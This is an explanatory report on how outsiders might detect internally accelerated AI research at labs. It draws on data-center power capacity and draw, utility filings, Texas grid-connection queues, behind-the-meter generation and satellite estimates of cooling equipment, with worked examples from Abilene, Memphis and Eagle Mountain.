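# Data-center power draw and satellite monitoring as signs of internal AI research

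## Why look at power use and satellite images for signs of AI research?

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic develop their AI models in data centers, which hold many thousands of specialised chips and can use as much electricity as a city. The models can now write code and run experiments, so a company can use them for its own research into better models. If this made the research much faster, the company would be the first to know and could keep the speedup secret for some time.

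Most of what outsiders know about a lab's internal work comes from what the lab chooses to publish, such as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, notes that labs have recently released useful data on how much AI speeds up their research, but could release much more. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for figures on what labs spend on running models for research and found almost none.

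Data centers are hard to hide because they need land, permits, cooling equipment and usually a grid connection, and much of this leaves a public record or is visible from orbit. In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025), a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, launched a free database of the largest sites, which it compiles from satellite images, permits and other public sources. Such records might not reveal a change in a lab's research, though, because the change might not require a new building.

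### A loop that needs no new chips

In a research loop, AI systems do AI research that improves the next AI systems, which then do more of the research. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes a software loop from two hardware loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. Software here covers training algorithms, synthetic data, improvements after training and ways of letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The distinction matters to outside observers because a boom in chip production would lead to construction that satellites can photograph, while better software runs on chips already in place.

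The hypothesis of a software-only intelligence explosion is that AI systems improving AI software could make progress accelerate rapidly, even on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, a lab has as many researchers as its chips can run. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more of them, or smarter ones, and these find the next improvement sooner. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further one takes more effort. Progress accelerates if the gain in research power from one improvement outweighs the added difficulty of the next. Otherwise, it slows down.

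In a 2025 modelling study for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that automating AI research would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. These estimates depend on assumed values for several factors, including the initial speed-up from automation and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

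### Do experiments hold the loop back?

The main objection is that machine learning research depends on experiments. Researchers find out whether an idea works by trying it on a model, and that takes computing power. A lab with a million AI systems doing research, but the same chips as before, might just end up with a long queue for the chips.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), puts the objection in a precise form before he answers it. He borrows a formula that economists use for output from labour and capital:

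Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K the computing available for research, L the amount of research labour, α the weight of computing relative to labour, and ρ a measure of how well labour can stand in for computing. If ρ is below zero, Y has a ceiling. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the labour term vanishes and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With α at one half, the ceiling is about 6 times today's pace when ρ is −0.4 and about 32 times when ρ is −0.2. When ρ is zero, there is no ceiling. Critics of the hypothesis took a value of ρ near −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing. At that value, no number of AI researchers, however capable, could speed up progress more than about sixfold.

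Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply well to AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while the hypothesis concerns changes of several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not the effect of making workers smarter or faster. Another reply is that the scarce input is experiments, and an algorithm twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many of them at the same level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. Davidson responds that the world's chips could support fewer and fewer experiments of that size over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

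This is evidence against a strict version of the objection, but it does not show how small an experiment can be and still help a lab learn about its largest models. Other evidence supports the objection. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithms for the main stage of training improved by about 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5 times a year at small scale. If the gains appear mainly in large runs, small experiments may miss them, and a fixed stock of chips would limit how much a lab gains from a better algorithm.

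Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case limited computing would not slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion but could well stop the later ones. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will multiply effective training compute (computing adjusted for better algorithms) by 100,000 within a year, a judgement he calls very tentative. There is little conclusive evidence so far. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate how well labour substitutes for experimental computing in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

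### How strong the loop is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the product of three elasticities to exceed 1. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in an input.

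One factor is the return to research, which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency and effort to both triple each year, so the ratio is 1. Another factor is how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms. They put this at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The last factor is how much research productivity rises for each extra point on the index. The product of the three exceeds 1 only if this rise is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

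For a rough check, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code with a model 16 points lower on the index, studies had found no conclusive gain. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is roughly 1.09). On these figures, the loop exists but does not yet sustain itself, and they think it is strengthening.

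The margin is smaller than it looks because it depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Besides the threefold annual improvement, the paper lists a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI of tenfold for the whole range of techniques. Using tenfold raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% exceeds. Other corrections work in the opposite direction. The fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, according to the paper, and research effort may now be growing much faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. METR, whose researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham co-wrote the paper, describes the calibration as very loose and does not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

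*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback in AI self-improvement with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the feedback is stronger, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. A lab can cross that threshold before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can also occur without crossing it. If the model is right, the scores of newly released systems would be a late and ambiguous sign, which is a reason to look at research inputs such as chips and electricity.

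### Power, energy and workloads

Power is the rate at which a site uses energy. For data centers, it is usually measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), with 1 GW equal to 1,000 MW. Energy is power added up over time, so a 1 MW load running for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that the average American household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day, which is the same as a steady 1.2 kilowatts. A monthly total in MWh is enough to calculate a site's average power, but not to tell whether the site ran steadily or in bursts.

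A site's power capacity is the most power its equipment or permits allow, and its power draw is what it uses at a given moment. IT power is the part of a site's power that goes to chips, servers and the network between them. The rest goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total site power divided by IT power, so at a PUE of 1.4, every megawatt of IT power comes with 0.4 MW of overhead. Operators normally calculate PUE from energy use over a period. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead uses a "peak PUE", which is total power capacity divided by IT power capacity, with a default of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

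With these terms one can get from a count of chips to the power of a site. Suppose a site holds 100,000 chips that use 1 kilowatt each at full load, a round number assumed for the example. Epoch AI estimates from the specifications of a recent Nvidia system that servers need 1.53 times the power of the chips inside them, and that all the IT equipment together needs 1.14 times the power of the servers. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the calculation is:

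- Chips: 100,000 × 1 kW = 100 MW
- IT power: 100 MW × 1.53 × 1.14 ≈ 174 MW
- Whole site: 174 MW × 1.4 ≈ 244 MW

Only about 41% of the electricity reaches the chips. With Epoch AI's default cooling assumption for the largest cloud companies, the same hardware would need about 209 MW, so the cooling assumption alone changes the estimate by 35 MW. If the 244 MW site ran at 70% of its capacity on average, it would use about 4,100 MWh a day.

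The chips can do several kinds of work. Training means running a model on data to change its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its responses. Inference means running a model without changing its parameters. Serving is inference that answers customers' requests, but labs also run a good deal of inference for themselves. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a lab has a model attempt a task many times and then trains it based on how well the attempts went. Each attempt, called a rollout, is inference done for the sake of training.

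Research uses every kind of work on this list, so it is not listed separately. An AI agent that designs an experiment and writes its code runs on inference, and the experiment itself may well be a training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments accounted for about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training of its models for only 10%.

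### Capacity, draw, kind of work and purpose

To tell whether a lab is using a data center for automated research, an observer needs to know how much power the site could use, how much it does use, what kind of work the chips do, and what the work is for. Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence of the next. Epoch AI describes the largest site in its database, which Amazon owns in New Carlisle, Indiana, as "drawing 1,037 MW", but that figure is an estimate of IT power capacity, not a meter reading. Epoch AI estimates that the 96 sites in the database have a total capacity of 19.6 GW and that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, which leaves roughly 4 to 8 GW unused.

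Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, illustrates the limits of this evidence. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's IT power capacity at 237 MW, using satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and regulatory filings. It names Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, as the user but marks this as speculative. If Omaha resembles the typical site, its IT equipment draws between about 140 and 190 MW on average, but this range comes from other data centers and Omaha could lie outside it. A meter reading would establish the actual draw, but not whether the lab was using the site to experiment, train models or serve them. Learning that the chips spend all day on inference would not help much either, because a model does the same kind of work on the same chips whether it writes code for a paying customer or for DeepMind's next experiment.

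## What do utility filings and grid requests reveal, and when?

The developer of a large data center needs permission from several authorities before the site can run, and most of these authorities keep public records. Outsiders can use the records to learn how much power the developer plans to use, often a year or more before the site opens. The records often leave out the name of the AI lab that will use the site, and they mostly stop once the site has power. A lab doesn't have to file anything when it puts its existing chips to a new use.

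### From land purchase to first power

The earliest records concern land and buildings. The buyer registers the purchase with the county, often under the name of a little-known subsidiary, and the developer applies to local and state offices for permission to build. These applications give floor areas, costs and planned completion dates, but usually not how many megawatts the building will need, so they are most useful for dating a building. One example is the data center in Abilene, Texas, the first site in OpenAI's Stargate programme of very large data centers. A state filing gave 24 December 2025 as the expected completion date for data halls in the second building, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* takes that as the day the building became fully operational. Satellite images from three weeks later fit the estimate.

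To get power from the grid, a developer files an interconnection request with the local utility, which works with the regional grid operator to study whether the lines can carry the extra load. The request includes the site's peak demand in megawatts and the date the developer wants the power. It can be filed years before the site is connected. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by the energy-data company Cleanview, reports that the wait for a connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven. Outsiders usually see little of the request. In Texas, the only public record is a set of slide decks with totals, according to *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an independent tracker by lli-radar that turns the slides into a dataset. Some companies disclose the status of their own requests. The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific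 Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites* describes one that announced the preliminary status of 600 MW at a single site.

The utility then signs a contract with the customer or applies a special tariff, which is a published set of prices and terms for very large users. The terms often include a minimum monthly payment. If the utility has to build power plants or transmission lines for the customer, it normally asks the state regulator to approve them, and that filing gives the size of the new equipment. Because large plants take years to build, the filing can appear years before the site reaches full power. Prices are often confidential, and sometimes the customer's name is too. Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* examines a filing in which the utility Entergy proposed new infrastructure, including a 2,262 MW gas plant, for an unnamed "significant customer" in northeastern Louisiana.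 Grid Status concludes from the size and location that the customer is Meta, whose Hyperion data center is under construction there. An unnamed customer with a 100 MW site would be much harder to identify.

Anyone who installs gas turbines or diesel backup generators normally needs an air permit from a state or local environmental agency. The application lists the number and type of machines and their maximum output or fuel use, so that the agency can calculate their pollution. Companies can ask the agency to withhold trade secrets, but much of the application stays public. Epoch AI found blueprints of the first two Abilene buildings in an air permit application. The capacity of the backup generators also roughly indicates a site's maximum draw, since they have to carry the load when the grid fails, although spare machines inflate the figure.

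The last step is energisation, when the grid operator allows the site to take power. In Texas, a site of 75 MW or more must first be part of a quarterly study of grid stability. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, told the state's regulator that it expected the study with a deadline of 1 August 2026 to cover six large loads, totalling about 1,959 MW, with planned connection dates in the first quarter of 2027 (ERCOT, 2026). Inclusion in the study therefore comes about five to eight months before a site gets power. ERCOT's presentation does not name the sites.

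### Why requests exceed what gets built

A place in the grid-connection queue costs little compared with a data center and is valuable when the wait is long. Suppose a lab wants 500 MW and asks three developers for offers. If each developer applies at two possible sites, the queue grows by 3,000 MW for a 500 MW project. Other developers apply before they have any customer, hoping to sell the site once it has a connection.

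As of June 2026, ERCOT was tracking requests to connect about 474 GW of large loads to the Texas grid, about 90% of them data centers (ERCOT, 2026). That is about five times the grid's record demand of 91 GW, set on 22 July, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). In September 2022, the queue was only 38 GW, according to lli-radar.

Very little of the queue is in operation. By lli-radar's count, ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW for energisation by March 2026 and had observed 3,883 MW in use. That is about 0.9% of the 439 GW in the queue that May, but it isn't a completion rate, because many of the requests are recent and data centers take years to plan and build. The 3,883 MW figure overstates the sites' combined draw. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) explains that it adds up each project's highest recorded consumption,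 even if the projects peaked at different times.

Joshua Rhodes, a researcher at the University of Texas quoted in Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026), expects about 20% of the requested load to materialise, based on what happened to power plants in earlier queues. That would be about 95 GW of the 474 GW requested, still more than the grid's record demand. But past power plant projects may be a poor guide to data centers, and the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

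Texas has tried to remove some of the excess with a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, which requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. In slides on how it would apply the law, the state's regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025), discussed keeping "phantom" load out of demand forecasts. If the duty to disclose stops at the state border, a developer that has also applied in Louisiana or Ohio could still escape notice.

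### The Texas pause and what followed

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking a grid connection. ERCOT stopped approving energisation for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Seventeen projects, with a planned peak demand of 6,608 MW, had completed every other step and now had to wait. The gap between the last study and first power became longer than usual for these sites, so forecasts based on the queue would have predicted new computing capacity too early.

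The regulator allowed ERCOT to continue processing projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Another firm, Baker Botts (2026), told its clients that ERCOT issued preliminary classifications on 3 September. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that 362 large users, with requests for 191.8 GW, qualified for ERCOT's first joint study of new loads, while another 373, with requests for more than 300 GW, did not. Both figures were open to dispute. The qualifying users alone requested about twice the grid's record demand.

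On 18 September, the regulator adopted milder connection rules than it had proposed in March. It dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to reach energisation milestones (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Both changes make it easier to keep a doubtful project in the queue. The state's environmental agency had meanwhile paused permits for the same data center projects, but it returned to normal review on 16 November (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

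ERCOT had not finished the audit by 3 December. It planned to finish by 10 December and present the findings to the regulator a week later. Through this process, ERCOT can get information that would be very valuable to outsiders. To check that a project is real, it can ask for property deeds, equipment purchase orders and, if the developer will not use the site itself, a binding contract with the customer. Such a contract would link a power request to a particular company, perhaps an AI lab.

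Little of this is likely to become public. ERCOT keeps individual answers confidential unless the developer agrees to release them. It asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates, and only six had said they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT then offered to publish the county instead of the exact location. It plans to publish the voluntary answers in January 2027 and will not list the projects that declined. The survey covers only sites that have yet to receive power, so it collects plans rather than the consumption of operating data centers.

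### What the records showed at Abilene

The Abilene campus has eight buildings. The table combines the main filings with Epoch AI's dates for when the buildings began operating. The figures for the buildings are running totals of IT power.

| Date | Event | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First substation | 200 MW |
| May 2024 | Land clearing for buildings 1 and 2 | – |
| August 2024 | Permit application for an on-site gas plant | 360 MW |
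| September 2025 | Building 1 in operation | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | Building 2 in operation | 206 MW |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 in operation (estimate) | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | Oracle confirms delivery of six buildings | 618 MW |
| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 in operation (estimate) | 824 MW |

Crusoe, which is building the campus, filed for the gas plant five months before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House. Texas approved it in six days, according to Cleanview. The permit was therefore public about a year before the first building opened, and it showed that someone was planning a very large site at Abilene, but not its final size. The first substation could deliver 200 MW, the gas plant could produce 360 MW, and Grid Status describes a planned campus of 1.2 GW. An observer who had only the substation record could have underestimated the campus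 by a factor of six.

Completion dates in the filings also slipped. Building permits gave March 2026 as the planned completion of buildings 3 and 4. On 22 April, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operating, which is the capacity of the first two buildings. Epoch AI estimates that buildings 3 and 4 were running by 23 May, while Cleanview cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that they were not online in June. The date in the permits was thus at least two months too early, and the two trackers disagree about when the buildings started running, even though Abilene is one of the most closely watched data centers. For the last two buildings, Epoch AI extrapolated from the pace of an earlier one, and Oracle has not confirmed the result.

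Power use can also drop sharply while capacity stays the same. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that the site went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Nobody had to amend a permit or a grid request because of these outages.

A planned expansion can continue even if its intended user changes. In September 2025, OpenAI and Oracle announced another 600 MW at Abilene. Argus Media reports that OpenAI had dropped the plan by March 2026, and that its head of computing infrastructure said the company would expand at other sites instead. Crusoe later signed up Microsoft to take the capacity. An outsider who had attributed those 600 MW to OpenAI would have named the wrong lab, even though the power figure was roughly right.

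### Power plants behind the meter

Some developers have started to build their own power plants to avoid waiting for the grid. The power these plants supply to a site is called behind-the-meter generation because it does not pass through the utility's meter. Cleanview counts 6.8 GW being built by the partners in Stargate alone. If the site also has a grid connection, the utility measures only what the site draws from the grid. If it has none, there may be no interconnection request. ERCOT confirms that such isolated sites generally fall outside its process, and National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the August pause may not have applied to them either.

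Utility filings and grid requests can omit much of a data center's power supply, as they did for Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It opened before the grid could supply all the electricity xAI wanted. That November the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the city's utility, approved 150 MW for the site. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 gas turbines with a combined capacity of about 420 MW in aerial photographs of the site. None had an air permit. The county health department said temporary turbines needed no permit for their first 364 days, which the group disputed. In July the department approved xAI's January application to keep 15 turbines, with a combined capacity of 247 MW. The company has since installed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi,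 for a second data center.

In Memphis, an observer who relied on the grid approval would have missed up to 420 MW of generation. The air permit covered fewer than half of the turbines in the photographs and came about a year after the site opened, whereas at Abilene the permit came first.

Plants of this kind are getting much larger. Amazon plans one of 7.65 GW in West Texas, equal to about 8% of the Texas grid's record demand. Such a plant would be very hard to build in secret because it needs land, gas pipelines and permits. But its daily output could remain private, especially if it never connects to the grid.

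The federal government publishes hourly output for many power plants. Under the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s Acid Rain Program, operators report each generating unit's hourly electrical output, fuel use and emissions. They submit the data within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so the data for a given hour become public roughly one to four months later. For a data center with no grid connection, the combined output of its units would be close to the site's total draw, apart from what batteries store or release. An hourly average doesn't show changes within the hour, but it would be far better than anything outsiders have for a site that runs on grid power.

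Many of the new plants probably fall outside the programme. It generally covers units that burn fossil fuel, serve a generator larger than 25 MW and produce electricity for sale. The 15 turbines in xAI's Memphis permit average about 16 MW each. Another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, is due to have more than 670 gas engines totalling 2.58 GW, or less than 4 MW each. A third, on New Mexico's border with Mexico, is due to use 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which do not burn their fuel. The ten turbines at Abilene are large enough, at 36.8 MW each, but coverage would still depend on whether their owner counts as selling the electricity. Coverage of Amazon's plant would depend on the same question if Amazon generates power only for itself.

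The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, has a lower threshold. It collects generation figures from grid-connected plants of 1 MW or more, monthly from some and annually from the rest. This should cover a plant like the one at Abilene, but not one fully isolated from the grid. A monthly total would show how much the turbines ran, but an observer would also need to know how much power the data center took from the grid to work out how much it used.

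### Who can see actual consumption

The utility and the data center's operator know how much power a site uses because the customer is billed for it. In Texas, the electricity market settles accounts in 15-minute intervals, so large customers' meters record at least that often. Under state law, the customer owns the data. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, publishes detailed operating data for individual generators after 60 days, but no similar rule makes data centers' meter records public, even after a delay.

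What outsiders get is mostly totals for a region or a country:

| Source | Finest detail | Delay | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's meter in Texas | 15 minutes, one site | Days | Only with the customer's consent |
| ERCOT load by zone | One hour, whole zone | About a day | Full |
| EPA plant data | One hour, one generating unit | One to four months | Full, for plants in the programme |
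| EIA plant data | One month, one plant | Two months or more | Full, for grid-connected plants |
| EU data center reports | One year, one site | At least four months | National and EU totals |

In 2026 the EIA also began asking data centers directly about their energy use, through pilot surveys in Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia. Its existing survey of commercial buildings keeps individual answers confidential by law and appears only every several years. A national data center survey on the same terms would improve estimates of the industry's power use, but it would not reveal how much power an individual company's site uses.

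European rules require more reporting. By 15 May each year, data centers in the European Union with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report their IT capacity, total energy consumption and several measures of efficiency for the previous calendar year. The European database publishes totals by country and for the whole union but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Even an observer with full access would have only one energy figure per year for each site and could not see changes from month to month.

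### How large a change would stand out?

Hourly load by zone is the fastest public source, and a large enough data center should affect it. The Stargate site in Abilene is in ERCOT's West zone, one of its smaller zones. Demand there had grown little over the previous five years, and it varies mainly with household heating and cooling. Grid Status expects Stargate's load to become visible in the zone's figures as more buildings open.

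To see how large a change would have to be, suppose an observer predicts the zone's average load for each day from the weather and the calendar. The prediction is never exact. If its typical error (one standard deviation) is a fraction e of the zone's load L, and the observer averages over n days with independent errors, a change stands out at three standard deviations when it exceeds:

ΔP = 3 × e × L / √n

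If the errors follow a bell curve and the typical error is 3% (a figure assumed for illustration), chance alone would produce an increase this large about once in 740 comparisons. Grid Status does not give the West zone's load, so the first row of the table uses Pennelec, a sparsely populated utility zone in Pennsylvania that Grid Status compares with West.

| Area | Peak load | Change visible in one day | Change visible over 25 days |
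|---|---|---|---|
| Pennelec zone | 2.9 GW | 260 MW | 52 MW |
| Louisiana and neighbouring areas | 33.3 GW | 3,000 MW | 600 MW |
| All of Texas | 91 GW | 8,200 MW | 1,640 MW |

If the full 1.2 GW campus at Abilene went from 60% to 80% of its capacity, the two ends of Epoch AI's typical range, its power draw would rise by 240 MW. This rise would stand out after two days in the figures for a zone the size of Pennelec, after about 156 days in those for Louisiana and its neighbours, and after more than three years in those for all of Texas.

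Those waiting times are optimistic, because errors on neighbouring days are not independent. A model that underestimates demand on the first day of a heatwave will probably do so on the second day too. Other customers also expand or close over the same months, which makes a gradual rise at one data center hard to isolate. An abrupt change is easier to detect, but it may have nothing to do with computing. In 2024, for example, large data centers in Virginia switched to backup power during a thunderstorm, which removed their load from the grid.

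Abilene's own power plant creates the same ambiguity. Its ten turbines can supply 368 MW, more than the 240 MW increase in the example. If Crusoe started them while the chips were working harder, the site's demand on the grid could fall. Grid Status expects the turbines to run mainly in summer and winter, when electricity is expensive, so an observer could use market prices to correct for some of this. The uncertainty would still be large unless the turbines' hourly output was also public.

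## What can optical satellite images and public trackers measure?

Optical satellites can photograph a data center even if its operator keeps the meter readings confidential. They record reflected sunlight, so their images show buildings, cooling equipment and generators, but nothing indoors. An analyst can estimate from the visible equipment how much power a site could use, usually to within a factor of 1.4. Actual power use is much harder to estimate from the images.

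### From a picture to megawatts

The best-documented method is the one behind Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI's analysts usually learn that a data center exists from company announcements, news reports and social media posts, though some of these give only a city or county. They then search the area for freshly cleared land and large new buildings, using Google Earth and free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission whose pixels are about ten metres wide. In Madison County, Mississippi, they found likely buildings and identified them as Amazon's by comparing them with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

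A modern AI data center usually has cooling units with visible fans, a row of backup generators along the building and a substation nearby. Warehouses can be just as big but lack this combination. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, doubts that anyone could reliably find data centers this way without some idea of where to look.

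Analysts use repeated images to see when land clearing starts, when the roofs go on and when building work ends. Some satellites photograph every place on Earth every five days, according to Cleanview, which uses their images in its tracker. Clouds can lengthen the gaps between usable images.

To estimate power, the analysts need much sharper images, with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. They first identify the type of cooling. A cooling tower evaporates water and has a few very large fans, while an air-cooled chiller is a box with many small ones. They count the units, count the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space of the unit. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the model predicts from these measurements how much heat each unit can remove. The IT power is then:

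IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The calculation includes a cooling overhead because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives the power of the whole site.

Google's data center in Omaha provides a check on the model's estimates of cooling capacity. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute corresponds to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit implies about 212 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

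Finally, Epoch AI estimates a site's computing capacity from its power. It calculates the number of chips by running its chips-to-power calculation in reverse. If it doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers the type from estimates of what the owner has bought, and assumes that chips go into service about three months after their sale. It then divides the chips' total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of one H100 (1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) to get the site's capacity in H100-equivalents.

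### How far off the estimates can be

Press reports give two figures for the error of this method, and Epoch AI has since revised the wording of one and the value of the other. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a warning that true cooling capacity can be up to twice or half the estimate, depending on the fan speed chosen. Epoch AI's page still gives a factor of two but now attributes it to the "operating point", which covers the cooling unit's running conditions more broadly. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* reports 80% confidence that the true power is between 66% and 150% of the estimate. Epoch AI now says that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, or between about 71% and 140% of it.

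The factor of two comes from product specifications, and Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned a site's true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, the model's results ranged from 77% to 118% of that figure. This is an easier test than it appears, because the errors were larger before Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, and some of the reference figures are themselves estimates.

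The model may be less accurate for unfamiliar designs. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW. They noticed the problem because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller mistake of the same kind could easily go unnoticed. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, even though a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

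### Moving fans at Eagle Mountain

The evidence for when Meta's data center in Eagle Mountain, Utah, opened comes mainly from two sharp images. Land clearing began in October 2023. In an image from 8 September 2025, construction equipment still surrounded the two buildings, but a few cooling fans were moving, which Epoch AI interprets as testing in *Meta Eagle Mountain*. By early May 2026, many fans were moving and cars stood at the entrances, which Epoch AI considers strong evidence that both buildings were operating.

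A still photograph can show movement because many satellite cameras record the different colours a fraction of a second apart. The colours line up on a stationary object, but a spinning fan blade turns slightly before the camera records the next colour, which leaves coloured fringes around the blade.

Epoch AI gives 7 December 2025 as the opening date, assuming that the buildings opened 90 days after the September image. No image shows the site on that day, and the two images are almost eight months apart, so they can't establish the date on their own. Cleanview also gives a 2025 opening for two Meta buildings at Eagle Mountain, which would be consistent with Epoch AI's date if they are the same two buildings.

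The estimated IT power is 133 MW. With an error of a factor of 1.4 either way, the true figure is probably between 95 and 186 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the buildings hold Nvidia B300 chips with a computing capacity of 151,000 H100-equivalents. That would be roughly 60,000 chips at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the ratio implied by Epoch AI's figures for a larger site with similar hardware. Cleanview lists the two buildings at 99 MW each, or 198 MW together. Its entries do not specify whether this is for IT equipment or the whole building, so cooling and other overhead could explain part of the difference from the 133 MW estimate.

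Moving fans are evidence that a site is getting rid of heat, but they are a poor measure of how much. The Federation of American Scientists' study notes that images do not show the fans' speed. The number of moving fans can also mislead, because an operator can save power by running many fans slowly when the chips are doing little. A fan's power use rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed while using about a quarter of the electricity.

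Fan speed also depends on the weather, so a site can slow its fans on a cold day without doing less computing. A cooler that blows outside air over pipes removes heat roughly in proportion to the airflow times the temperature difference between the coolant and the air. With coolant at 40°C, the same airflow removes about twice as much heat when the air is at 10°C as when it is at 25°C.

At Eagle Mountain, the weather probably strengthens the evidence. Early September is usually warmer there than early May, so equal loads should produce more fan movement in the September image. The May image showed more, which suggests that the buildings gave off much more heat in May. That is good evidence that they had gone from testing to operation, but it is not enough to tell whether they were running at 60% or 80% of capacity.

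### Why construction is easier to follow than operation

The Federation of American Scientists' study concludes that optical images are better for tracking construction than later activity. Its author helped annotate images for Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent check on the method. It does include a useful test of a company's claim. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the "steel structures" of its 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from 3 April shows that the foundations were still unfinished. The steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

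In October 2024 the company promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was giving December 2026 for an "initial project phase". An observer who saw the slow progress in the images would have had good reason to doubt the original date.

Once a site is finished, there are fewer large changes to photograph. Vehicles are a weak sign of activity, according to the study, because they show only that staff are probably there. They do help in deciding whether a site has opened, and Epoch AI uses parked cars only for that purpose at Eagle Mountain, together with the moving fans. A lab that switched its chips to automated research would not necessarily need more staff on site, so the number of parked cars might not change.

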